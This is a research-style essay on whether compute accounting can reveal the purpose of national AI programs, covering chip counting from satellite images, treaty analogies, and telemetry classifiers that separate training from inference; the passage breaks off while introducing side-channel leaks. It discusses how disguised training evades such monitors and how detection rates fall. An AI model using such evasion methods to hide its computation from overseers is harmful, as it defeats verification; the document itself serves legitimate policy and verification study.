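# Why compute accounting cannot reveal the purpose of an AI research program

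## What inspectors can count, and what rivals want to know

Compute accounting is a proposed way for states to check on each other's artificial intelligence (AI) programs. An operator records what a stock of AI chips did, and inspectors check the record to work out how much chip time remains unexplained. Arms-control researchers like the idea because advanced AI takes a great deal of hardware, and hardware is easier to find and count than software. But a government that fears a rival's program also wants to know its purpose, which could be to develop products to sell, protect the rival's own networks, or break into someone else's.

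Governments have begun to talk about such fears. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and their leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as Stan reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The two countries will also set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Neither step sends inspectors into data centers. An agreement to limit AI development probably would, and several research groups have worked out what those inspectors might examine.

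### Terms

CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, defines compute as the processing resource that a computational task requires. It is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) put the training of that year's most powerful systems at about 10²⁵ FLOP.

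A training run is the computation that sets or adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference means running the trained model to produce that output, such as an answer, a picture or code. The public uses AI through inference, but developers also run a great deal of it for themselves, which is called internal inference. Training and inference both run on clusters, which are groups of chips with connections fast enough to share one job. Clusters sit in data centers, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, notes in its definition of an AI data center that one site may be used to experiment on, train and deploy models.

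Chips differ in speed, so a count of chips alone can be misleading. Epoch AI's *Methodology* converts each site's peak performance into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. One H100 counts as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second.

In automated AI research, AI agents propose, code, run or analyse a large share of the experiments used to develop new AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a loop that could follow, in which AI helps engineers build better AI, which is then more useful for building the next generation. It says the early stages are arguably already visible in the work of coding agents. Such a research program uses its chips for both inference and training. An agent does inference when it writes the code for an experiment and when it reads the results, while the experiment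 itself may be a training run of a few minutes or a few weeks. Engineers call any such job a workload, a term that describes what the hardware does but not why someone ordered the job.

### What an inspector could observe

Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods by the consent they need. A state can use some of them alone, while others depend on access granted by the inspected state or on rules for the hardware. The quantities themselves are simpler to sort by whether the inspector can work from outside the site, needs the records of the provider (the company that runs the chips or rents them out), or has to enter the building.

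| Quantity | From outside | From provider records | On site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Estimate from cooling equipment; customs data | Inventories | Direct count |
| Location of chips | Satellite images, building permits | Inventories | Visits, then cameras to show that the chips stay |
| Power draw | Estimate of capacity; data from the electricity grid | Operator's own metering | Sensors close to the chips |
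| Network traffic | Volume crossing the site boundary, if monitors stand there | Traffic logs | Taps on the links between chips |
| Number and size of training runs | Not directly | Usage logs, declarations | Chip logs, re-running of declared jobs |
| Inference volume | Not directly | Usage logs, declarations | Chip logs, network taps |
| Use over time | Signs that a building is running | Usage logs | Continuous readings |

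Outsiders can use satellite images to estimate how many chips an AI data center holds. These data centers produce so much heat that most need outdoor cooling equipment, which Epoch AI's analysts look for in the images, along with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The analysts count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and convert that into the electrical power available to the computers. They then divide by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and the network, to get the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that four in five of its power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

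Some of the misses are large. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts first mistook one type of cooling unit for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent, so much of the total may be at sites not yet in the public record.

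Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) illustrates what the method yields for a single site. Horinger is a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. The analysts estimated that its first building began operating in June 2025, because the structure was complete and colored streaks on the fans suggested that they were turning. In March 2026, they took water vapor above the cooling towers as a sign that the building was still operating. With some help from company disclosures, they worked out the number of chips, their location, their power and a rough history of their use without visiting the site. The entry lists Huawei as the owner of the chips but doesn't identify who uses them.

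The owner of a computing site is often not its user. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic, another AI developer, as its user. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a machine's location does not establish who uses it, because customers can rent many of these systems remotely. Rental terms are often secret, and even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who has which share of its computing capacity.

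According to CSET, many large companies already log their compute use by project, and the big cloud providers give customers tools to do the same. But CSET found no generally accepted standard for these logs, and two companies, or two divisions of one company, may count the same job differently. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would build on the light monitoring of customers that cloud providers do today, have operators declare their workloads, and send inspectors in person.

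Once inside, inspectors can begin with very little technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that they visit the data centers, count the chips and install cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave. Finding out what the chips do requires more technology. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe three technical routes: security features in the chips that log their activity, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that record physical readings such as power use. They also list human sources of evidence, namely whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Much of the equipment either does not exist yet or has not been tested against a determined state. Granting access is also a risk for the inspected state,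 because readings that reassure a rival can also reveal secrets.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists the amount of compute, its division between training and inference, and its location among the things that inspectors could verify now or in the near future. According to the brief, tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors can confirm energy use and patterns of communication, but not what is being computed. The brief also lists, as something a regime might check, whether an AI system serves a particular industry such as healthcare, finance or the military. That item may interest a nervous rival most, but the brief does not explain how to check it.

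### Why a rival asks about purpose

This interest comes from an old problem in international relations. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, even if it has no wish to attack anyone. Bars on a house's windows alarm only criminals, but the navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open was bound to worry any country with a coast to raid, trade to cut off or colonies to isolate. When Germany built its own fleet before the First World War, the British concluded that it could only be a weapon against them.

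Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage, and on whether observers can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other. If they can, the dilemma nearly vanishes, because peaceful states can recognize one another, an aggressor reveals itself by acquiring offensive arms, and a treaty can ban those arms. If they cannot, peaceful states acquire the same weapons as aggressors, and observers can infer little about a state's intentions from its arsenal. Jervis called this situation "doubly dangerous" when the attacker also has the advantage, because even a state that is content with what it has may then find attack the best way to keep it.

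Diplomats between the two world wars spent a lot of time trying to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought this was hopeless because the answer depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. The British Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that even with a blurred line, there are cases everyone knows to be on one side or the other. Jervis saw some truth in both views. Fortifications support Simon's, since they are about as defensive as a weapon can be. Anti-aircraft weapons support Madariaga's, since they seem just as harmless but protected the Egyptian forces that attacked Israel in 1973.

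Observers also infer a project's purpose from whether it could make money. Jervis noted that new transport links alarm other states more if they have no commercial value, because then only a military motive can explain them. Large AI data centers don't provide this clue, because almost any of them could make money.

Rendall and colleagues apply the dilemma to the United States and China. Some writers believe that the first state to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could dominate all the others, and that possibility alone could set off an arms race. They add that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", so rivals are likely to disagree about who is ahead. Counting chips gives a rival some idea of how large the effort is, but the rival must still guess what it will produce and whom it will be used against.

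Scholars of arms control use the word "distinguishability" for how easily an observer can tell one use of a technology from another, such as military from civilian. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, borrows two contrasting examples from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else, while a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Daley places AI clusters between the two. Their size, power and cooling make them well suited to monitoring, but one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs.

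### Three states with the same hardware

For example, three states might each run an automated research program on 100,000 H100-equivalent chips for 90 days. State A wants products to sell, State B wants to protect its own networks, and State C wants to attack the networks of others.

Programs of this size are plausible and no longer exceptional. Colossus 1 set the record for a single site when it reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and by Epoch AI's count the record has since doubled about every seven months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger, which is a little smaller than the sites in the example, at 7 percent of the capacity of the largest data center. At Horinger's ratio of power to compute, each of the three programs would need about 210 megawatts. The programs also fit Baker and colleagues' category of large-scale use, which means thousands of chips for several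 months.

If the chips run continuously, each state has 216 million chip-hours. At peak speed, that is about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, or 150 times the figure Wasil and colleagues gave for a leading 2024 model. Real workloads run well below peak speed, but even at a third of it, a state could complete about fifty training runs of that size. Or it could complete a few of them, along with a very large number of small experiments, and run agents on the remaining chips.

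Assume that nobody hides chips, falsifies a log or tampers with a meter. Research on verification focuses mostly on such cheating, with good reason, but including it here would only confuse matters. All three states have the same type of hardware and start with equally capable models. The inspectors receive hourly figures for every quantity in the table for the full 90 days. They see no code, prompts or training data, and they interview no one.

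The three records will differ, but so would the records of two programs with the same aim, because experiments fail at different times and managers have different habits. Only a difference that comes from the aim matters. Suppose someone removes the names from the three records and shuffles them. An inspector who guesses will match all three to the right states one time in six. Which observations, if any, would differ between A, B and C in a way that lets the inspector do better?

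## What the purpose of a research program means

States A, B and C want different things from their research. An inspector could look for that difference in the task the AI system learns to do, who ordered the work, what people do with the results, or what the country's leaders are planning. People call all of these the program's purpose, even though one can change while the others stay the same.

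### Four senses of the word

The objective is what the developers optimize the system for. In training, software scores the system's output and adjusts the parameters to improve the score. Engineers call the scoring rule a reward function, or a loss function if lower scores are better. The sponsor is whoever orders the work, and usually pays for it. The use is what people do with the results, and the intention is what the program's leaders plan to do with them.

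| Sense | Where to look | When it becomes fixed | Physical trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Reward function, training data, instructions to research agents | Before each training run, though the next run may have a different one | Code and data in the cluster's memory and storage |
| Sponsor | Contract, budget, cloud account | Usually before the work starts | Paper and payments, mostly away from the chips |
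| Use | Deployment records, logs of the finished system | After there are results, and again with each new use | Products, repairs to a network, break-ins or weapons, often elsewhere and later |
| Intention | Leaders' minds, sometimes memos and plans | Perhaps never | None, unless someone writes it down or acts on it |

The objective is the closest of these to the hardware. For an AI agent that looks for security flaws, it might be one point for every flaw that a checking program confirms. That rule is a few lines of code, which an inspector with only chip-hours and power readings cannot see. An inspector who read the code would learn what earns the agent points, but not what its owner will do with the flaws. An automated research program may also have thousands of objectives, because each small training run has its own.

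Sponsors leave records, but these can be misleading. A ministry can pay for research through a university, and a company can start with its own money, hoping an army will buy the result. Use is harder to determine because a trained model is a file. Its owner can sell access to one copy and give another to the armed forces, and could do either long after a 90-day inspection ends.

Intention is the hardest sense of "purpose" to apply. People within a government may disagree about what a program is for, and some plans are conditional. For example, leaders may intend to sell a model in peacetime but give it to the army if war breaks out. Such a program is not simply economic or offensive, even to the people running it. A rival worried about the program cares mainly about use and intention, but neither has to be settled while the chips are running.

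### How the senses come apart

A model that a company develops can end up with a military user. OpenAI developed its o-series reasoning models as commercial products. In August 2025 the NNSA (2025), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, announced that the models were running on a classified supercomputer, one of several such arrangements between AI companies and governments. A count of the chips that trained them would have measured the compute used for a company's product development.

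Leaders with defensive intentions can also pay for research that someone else uses to attack. Suppose State B's leaders order a search for flaws in the software that runs their power stations, and want every flaw fixed. A year later, an intelligence agency takes the list and breaks into foreign power stations that still run the old version. An inspector who had read the leaders' minds during the 90 days would have reported a defensive program, and would have been right about their intentions at the time.

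A program's researchers may not know its purpose. Most workers at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War learned what the uranium was for only after the bombing of Hiroshima. Interviewing them earlier would have revealed little about the purpose, even if they answered honestly. AI agents make this kind of secrecy easier, because their instructions can describe a technical task without mentioning the customer.

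Records of a research program cannot contain a decision made after the research ends. Suppose State A's leaders really do plan to sell products, the research finishes in March, and a new government gives the model to the army in June. Inspectors could not have found that decision in March, even if they had read every line of code. Such decisions are often predictable. For example, an army is more likely to end up using a model from a program it pays for than from one that a supermarket chain pays for. But that prediction depends on knowing who the sponsor is, which a count of chips doesn't show.

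### A shield that helps its owner attack

An economic end is to produce goods and income, a defensive end is to protect one's own people and systems, and an offensive end is to gain the ability to attack or coerce others. These definitions work well enough for a grocery delivery service or a plan to invade a neighbor, but a missile shield is harder to classify.

Suppose a country has a shield that can stop 20 nuclear missiles, and its rival has 200. If the rival fires all 200 first, 180 get through and the shield makes little difference. If the country with the shield strikes first and destroys 185 missiles on the ground, the shield can stop the 15 that the rival has left. Although the shield itself never hurts anyone, it is far more useful to a country that attacks first than to one that waits.

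The shield is defensive if judged by what it physically does, but that standard leaves out what worries the rival. If the standard were what the shield makes possible, hardly anything would count as defensive, because bomb shelters, sturdy power grids and a strong economy all make a war easier to survive and therefore easier to start.

An owner who had ruled out ever striking first could still want the shield, because it would stop an accidental launch or an attack by a third country with ten missiles. The rival can't tell whether this owner would by counting interceptors, because the answer depends on the owner's plans. A larger shield wouldn't settle the question either. One that stopped all 200 missiles would protect its owner from a first strike, but it would also leave the rival with no way to hit back. "Defensive" and "offensive" therefore describe people's aims better than their equipment,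 since the same equipment can serve both aims.

Deterrence raises a similar problem in AI research. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* describes the challenges of a large US government program to automate science with AI. One challenge is to use AI to help trace nuclear material, or the debris of a nuclear explosion, back to its source. The work is laboratory forensics, but its stated value lies in "the credible commitment of American retaliation". The purpose is defensive because the threat of retaliation is meant to prevent an attack, but this works only if the United States is able to retaliate.

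### Weapons defined by purpose

Treaty negotiators faced the same difficulty with germs and poisons, and wrote purpose into the definition of a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, according to the *Biological Weapons Convention* page of UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. In Article I, member states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs or toxins whose types and quantities have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic means preventing disease, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine. Whether it may grow fifty liters is a matter of judgment, and the convention has no inspectors to make that judgment.

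The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, has inspectors who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Under Article II, toxic chemicals are weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception holds only if their "types and quantities" are consistent with those purposes. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons. They also include military purposes that do not involve poisoning anyone, such as using a toxic rocket fuel.

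This approach is called the general purpose criterion. According to the OPCW's *What Is A Chemical Weapon?*, the treaty lists the permitted purposes without describing a weapons purpose, and a toxic chemical intended for anything else is a weapon. *What is a chemical weapon?*, an article on the disarmament website The Trench, explains that this has the advantage of covering chemicals that nobody has invented yet. The ban also covers ordinary chemicals such as chlorine, which is an industrial chemical when intended for a commercial product but a chemical weapon if someone makes or stores it to poison people, even if nobody ever releases it.

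Inspectors cannot see what someone intends, so they must rely heavily on the second condition, which the OPCW calls the principle of consistency. They can compare the type and amount of a chemical with the purpose its owner gives. This works well for sarin, a nerve agent with virtually no peaceful use. The OPCW acknowledges that it is harder to decide cases involving chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which armies used as weapons in the First World War and manufacturers still put into many commercial products. Article II also sets some numerical limits that don't require inspectors to judge purpose. For example, a plant that can make less than one tonne a year of the most closely controlled chemicals does not count as a chemical weapons production facility.

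The same comparison for compute could expose a false declaration, for example if a state claimed to run a small translation service but filled a hall with 100,000 AI chips. But companies already use more chips than that to develop commercial AI, so a large amount is not suspicious in itself. Compute also has no equivalent of sarin, because no type of arithmetic is useful only to an attacker.

### The Genesis Mission

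President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), opens with a section headed "Purpose". In one sentence of that section, Trump promises faster scientific discovery, stronger national security, energy dominance, more productive workers and a better return on public research money. The Department of Energy was to build a single platform for all these goals, with supercomputers and cloud services for training, simulation and inference, and AI agents to explore designs, evaluate experiments and automate research.

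Even the Genesis Mission's sponsor is hard to name. The White House leads the mission and the Department of Energy runs the platform. By November 2026 the mission involved 20 federal agencies and 297 projects across 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are among the companies giving $2.4 billion in tools and compute credits. If one of these companies ran a Genesis project in its own data center, inspectors would find a commercial owner and commercial chips, even though the work was for the government.

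The program's uses are open-ended by design, because the order requires the Secretary of Energy to review the list of research challenges every year. Officials announced 26 challenges in February 2026 and had expanded the list to 33 by July. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, reported that the new ones include faster design of weapons components. Military uses were already part of the program when the Department of Energy announced the first 26. Its under secretary for nuclear security, Brandon Williams, spoke then of using AI to modernize the nuclear deterrent and safeguard critical infrastructure.

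Drug discovery is also on the list, and its planned workflow resembles the one for weapons. For drugs, AI models are meant to predict which compounds might treat which diseases, and automated laboratories will test the most promising ones. For weapons, AI agents are meant to turn requirements into simulations, design the most informative tests and sort the results for human experts. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, takes part in both challenges. According to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team*, the platform also combines data, models and agents from the department's civilian and nuclear-security sides.

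The Department of Energy lists the weapons challenge under "Protecting the Nation from Emerging Threats". The White House puts it under "Building American Industrial Strength" in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), promising that better large metal castings and forgings will boost industry. The Department of Energy justifies the work by pointing to adversaries who want to speed up their own weapons development, and expects it to deliver conventional and nuclear weapons much sooner. The government has described one project as economic, defensive and a source of military power, and there is no obvious reason to think any of these descriptions is insincere.

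A perfect count of the platform's chips would show how large the program is. With usage logs, inspectors could also work out how much computing went to training, simulation and inference. They would need logs that list jobs by project to learn how much went to childhood cancer research and how much to warheads. Accurate project logs would show a great deal about how the computing was used, but inspectors would still have to decide how to classify a project that its own government lists under two headings.

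### Venado

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, inaugurated the Venado supercomputer in April 2024, and researchers used it for open science for about a year. On 30 January 2025, the laboratory announced that it would install OpenAI's models on Venado and move the machine to a classified network. The move was complete by 28 August, when Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that Venado was running the o3 model for national security research. Scientists had previously used Venado to study new materials, DNA and disease treatment, and the resilience of the energy grid. The new work was to include the aging of plutonium and safeguards against biological threats.

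| Sense | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Objective | OpenAI had set o3's objective in training, before the model reached Venado. Scientists' own jobs had new subjects and probably new objectives. |
| Sponsor | The laboratory and the NNSA remained in charge, with OpenAI as a new supplier. |
| Use | It changed from open science to national security research. |
| Intention | It did not change, according to the laboratory. |

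Mark Chadwick, who oversees computing at the laboratory, said in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025) that the plan had always been to put Venado on the secure network, and that rapid progress in AI had made the move happen quickly. If that is right, Venado had a national security purpose in one sense and an open scientific purpose in another for its whole first year. Chadwick was speaking as the move took place, so his account is weaker evidence of the original intention than a plan from 2024 would be. The partners also described their aims differently. The Washington Times (2025) reported that OpenAI spoke of reducing the risk of nuclear war, while the laboratory hoped for help with threat detection, cybersecurity, disease prevention and basic science.

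The laboratory built Venado with 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, each of which includes a processor of the same generation as the H100, and 920 chips without such a processor. That makes it about a fortieth the size of the programs in the three-state example. An inspector who counted the chips before and after the move would have got the same number.

Fuller accounting might have shown an inspector that something had changed. Traffic to the outside world should have fallen when Venado left the open network, and inference should have risen once scientists began to use o3. But a drug company that moved its research to a closed network and licensed the same model would produce the same readings.

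Los Alamos has since ordered two machines, Mission and Vision, that are easier to compare. Mission will do only classified work, and Vision will be available for unclassified work (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Both use Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform and will have similar AI capabilities. Vision's unclassified projects will include national security as well as energy modeling and biomedicine, so the two machines do not divide military from civilian research.

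The hardware may still hint at a program's purpose. Weapons scientists helped analyze the jobs that the Mission supercomputer would run, and that analysis shaped its processors and overall design, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026). An inspector who knew the exact mix of chips might therefore guess that the owner runs complex physics simulations. Hardware is a weaker clue to the purpose of AI agents, because Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026) describes a plan to run them on the same Vera and Rubin chips in both machines.

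## Telling training from inference by physical signals

A chip's power draw, temperature, memory use and network traffic all depend on what it is computing. Workload classification uses such readings, called telemetry, to infer what type of workload is running. Much of its appeal is that inspectors could do it without seeing the operator's code or data. If the records of States A, B and C contain any trace of each program's purpose, it would have to be in readings like these.

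### How training differs from inference

During inference, the chip runs each token (a word or piece of a word) through the model's layers to produce a prediction. This is called the forward pass. Training starts the same way, but the software then compares the prediction with the right answer and works back through the layers to find how much each parameter contributed to the error. This backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Training on a given text therefore takes about three times as much computing and energy as inference on it, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026) explain in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. An operator can spread that energy use over a longer period but can't train the model without it.

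After the backward pass, the chip adjusts the parameters in a step called the optimizer update. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this step makes training stand out most. The chip spends the step mainly moving numbers in and out of memory, so its arithmetic circuits do little and its power briefly drops. Inference has no such step because the parameters stay fixed.

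Inference has two stages. The chip first processes the prompt, calculating at close to full speed because it can handle many tokens together. It then generates the answer one token at a time and spends much of that stage waiting for memory. The first stage can look a lot like training. Rahman and Tajdari compared workloads by how much arithmetic they do for each piece of data fetched from memory, and 101 of the 286 non-training setups they tried fell within the range for training. A single snapshot is therefore not enough, and a classifier needs readings taken over time.

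Power use in large training runs also rises and falls in a regular cycle, because thousands of chips work on the same step and must combine their results before starting the next one. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this as a cycle of about one second, in which the chips calculate together and then draw about 30 percent less power while they exchange data. Scher and Thiergart note that when Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, power use across the data center jumped by tens of megawatts at a time. Inference requests arrive and finish at different times, so the power use of a server that handles many of them usually has no regular cycle.

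Training and inference differ most in the traffic between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart worked through an example in which each group of 128 chips trains its own copy of the Llama model on different data. After every step, each group must send a proposed correction for each of the model's 405 billion parameters. At two bytes per correction, that is about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second. A group doing inference needs to receive only text. Even at 40,000 tokens a second, this takes 85 kilobytes a second, about 1.5 million times less. Newer training methods send corrections less often and compress them, which might cut training traffic 10,000-fold, but training would still need about 150 times as much as inference.

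| Signal | Training | Inference: reading the prompt | Inference: writing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic per token | About three forward passes | One forward pass | One forward pass |
| What limits the speed | Mostly arithmetic, with pauses to update and communicate | Arithmetic | Memory |
| Parameters in memory | Change at every step | Fixed | Fixed |
| Power pattern | Regular cycle across many chips | Short bursts as requests arrive | Irregular |
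| Traffic for a group of 128 chips | 131 gigabytes a second each way | 85 kilobytes a second in | 17 kilobytes a second out |

### Nine counters, read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari tested how well a classifier could use such differences. They used nine counters built into Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. The counters measure processor activity, memory activity, memory use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the computer. Reading them once a second doesn't measurably slow the chip.

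The experiment covered 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip with 6 gigabytes of memory to a data center chip with 192. Training accounted for 867 of the runs, and the researchers had disguised 421 of those as other work. Another 352 runs were inference, including chatbots, speech recognition and image generation. The remaining 185 included physics simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips.

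The researchers cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each one, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. They then used labeled windows to build a random forest, a program that sorts examples by combining the votes of several hundred decision trees. They tested it on windows from other runs, where it distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It correctly identified 98.9 percent of the training and misclassified 3.06 percent of the other work as training. When built with windows from eight GPU models, it was at least 99 percent accurate on undisguised work on the ninth.

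Disguised training was harder to detect. Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds inventing new disguises and then improving the classifier. The classifier reliably caught disguises once it had learned from examples of them. On the hardest unfamiliar disguises, which they had designed with inside knowledge of an earlier version, its accuracy was between 43 and 87 percent, so at worst it missed more than half of the training. That would worry anyone enforcing a ban on training, but States A, B and C are not disguising anything.

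Each test ran on a single machine with at most eight GPUs, while the largest training runs use tens of thousands. The researchers expect large runs to remain distinctive because the chips have to communicate so much, but they did not test this. They also assumed that the operator could not falsify the counters, and preventing that would require secure hardware.

### Three hundred false alarms

Even with a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent, most alarms could be false, because most jobs on a large cloud service may be legitimate. Suppose inspectors check 10,000 jobs that involve no training and ten secret training runs, and the classifier gives one verdict on each. It would raise about 306 false alarms and probably catch all ten training runs. The inspectors would then have about 316 alarms to investigate, and about 97 percent of them would be false.

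Continuous monitoring makes this worse, because Rahman and Tajdari measured the error rate per 30-second window. A chip that runs only inference for a day produces 2,880 windows, and at the same rate about 88 of them would look like training. The errors would probably be concentrated in a few jobs that are hard to classify. Inspectors could require several suspicious windows in a row before acting. They could also demand stronger evidence for each alarm, but they would then miss more training.

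Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) anticipated this problem in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which proposed that cloud companies use data they already collect to classify their customers' workloads. Earlier classifiers had reached 95 percent accuracy at telling AI workloads apart, but Heim and colleagues thought even a 5 percent error rate might be too high when an error could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The newer results are better and cover customers who try to hide what they are running, but a human still has to investigate the alarms.

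### Instruments outside the operator's control

An inspector who doesn't trust a chip's own counters could instead measure the current the chip draws. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 GPU and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models not in its training data. The probe belongs to the inspector, so the operator has to change the computation to disguise it. The disguises Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

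A meter for a whole data center would be easier to install and guard than a probe on every chip. Kimpson and colleagues looked for the repeating pattern of training in simulated readings from such a meter. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs. No one has yet tried it on measurements from a real data center full of training chips.

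Such a detection shows only that the power follows a regular cycle. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a similar cycle could come from a non-AI program running in a loop, inference requests sent at fixed intervals, or a large batch of tests on a finished model. An automated research program is likely to run many such batches, because its agents have to test each new version of a model. Someone reading the meter could therefore mistake part of the research program's inference for training.

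Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current of one GPU while it did permitted work: reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. A program then flagged anything that looked different from these recordings. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training, without having learned from any examples of training. It raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the GPU was active for only about half an hour of that time.

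An alarm from this system means that the chip is doing something the operator did not declare, which may not be training. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI work, the alarm was on 99.8 percent of the time. The system also flagged a run in which the chip did all the computation for training but discarded every update, so no model learned anything. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which is a reason to ask the operator for an explanation and may turn out to be an honest mistake.

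### None of the classes is a purpose

These classifiers sort workloads into training, inference and other computing. A perfect one would show the inspectors of States A, B and C when each chip was doing which. But all three states do both training and inference, and the labels don't show whether the work is for selling products, protecting networks or attacking them. Training a model to read cancer scans and training one to write malicious software would both be correctly labeled as training. Raising the accuracy from 98.2 to 100 percent would fix the remaining mislabeled workloads but would not reveal what any of them were for.

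Someone could try to train a classifier to label jobs by purpose, using telemetry from, say, 500 jobs at software companies and 500 at intelligence agencies. It might work on those thousand jobs, but probably by learning the habits of the two groups, such as which models they prefer and how large their jobs are. It would then fail as soon as an agency bought a company's model and ran it in the usual way. The classifier could detect purpose itself only if purpose changed what the chips physically do.

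More detailed measurements can identify more than the three broad classes. Rahman and Tajdari describe a system called WAVE, which can distinguish families of inference workloads with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. It reads 24 specialized counters, which adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time. Even if a faster version could identify exactly which model a chip was running, inspectors would still not know what people were asking it, and a general-purpose model can answer questions on almost any subject.

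Scher and Thiergart note that a model answering questions about sports looks much like the same model answering questions about cybersecurity. The software turns "goalkeeper" and "firewall" into one or more tokens each, and represents every token as a list of numbers of the same length. Each list goes through the same number of layers, where the chip multiplies it by tables of parameters whose size does not depend on the subject. If the questions are equally long, a 500-token answer about football therefore takes about as much arithmetic, memory and time as one about a network break-in. Similarly, training on a batch of sports reports produces as many corrections to the parameters as training on an equally long batch of security reports.

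Heim and colleagues similarly judged in 2024 that cloud companies could probably work out a large workload's type and how much compute it used, but not what kind of data it was training on, unless they looked at the customer's code or data. Their proposed procedure includes a question about the workload's intended purpose, but the customer would supply the answer. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) makes the same distinction and leaves the choice of training data to more detailed verification.

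### Signals that leak content

The sports example has a serious weakness, because questions about sports and cybersecurity may produce similar signals but not identical ones. The cybersecurity answers may be longer or contain more code, and a sensitive enough instrument might detect the difference. Security researchers have spent decades recovering secrets from power use, timing and radio emissions, and have recently begun applying these methods to language models.

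*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that an eavesdropper can sometimes recognize the subject of an encrypted conversation with a chatbot. Web encryption hides the words of a message but not its length. Most chatbots send their answers a token or a few tokens at a time, so an eavesdropper sees a series of packets that vary in size and timing. McDonald and Bar Or suspected that these patterns would differ from one subject to another.

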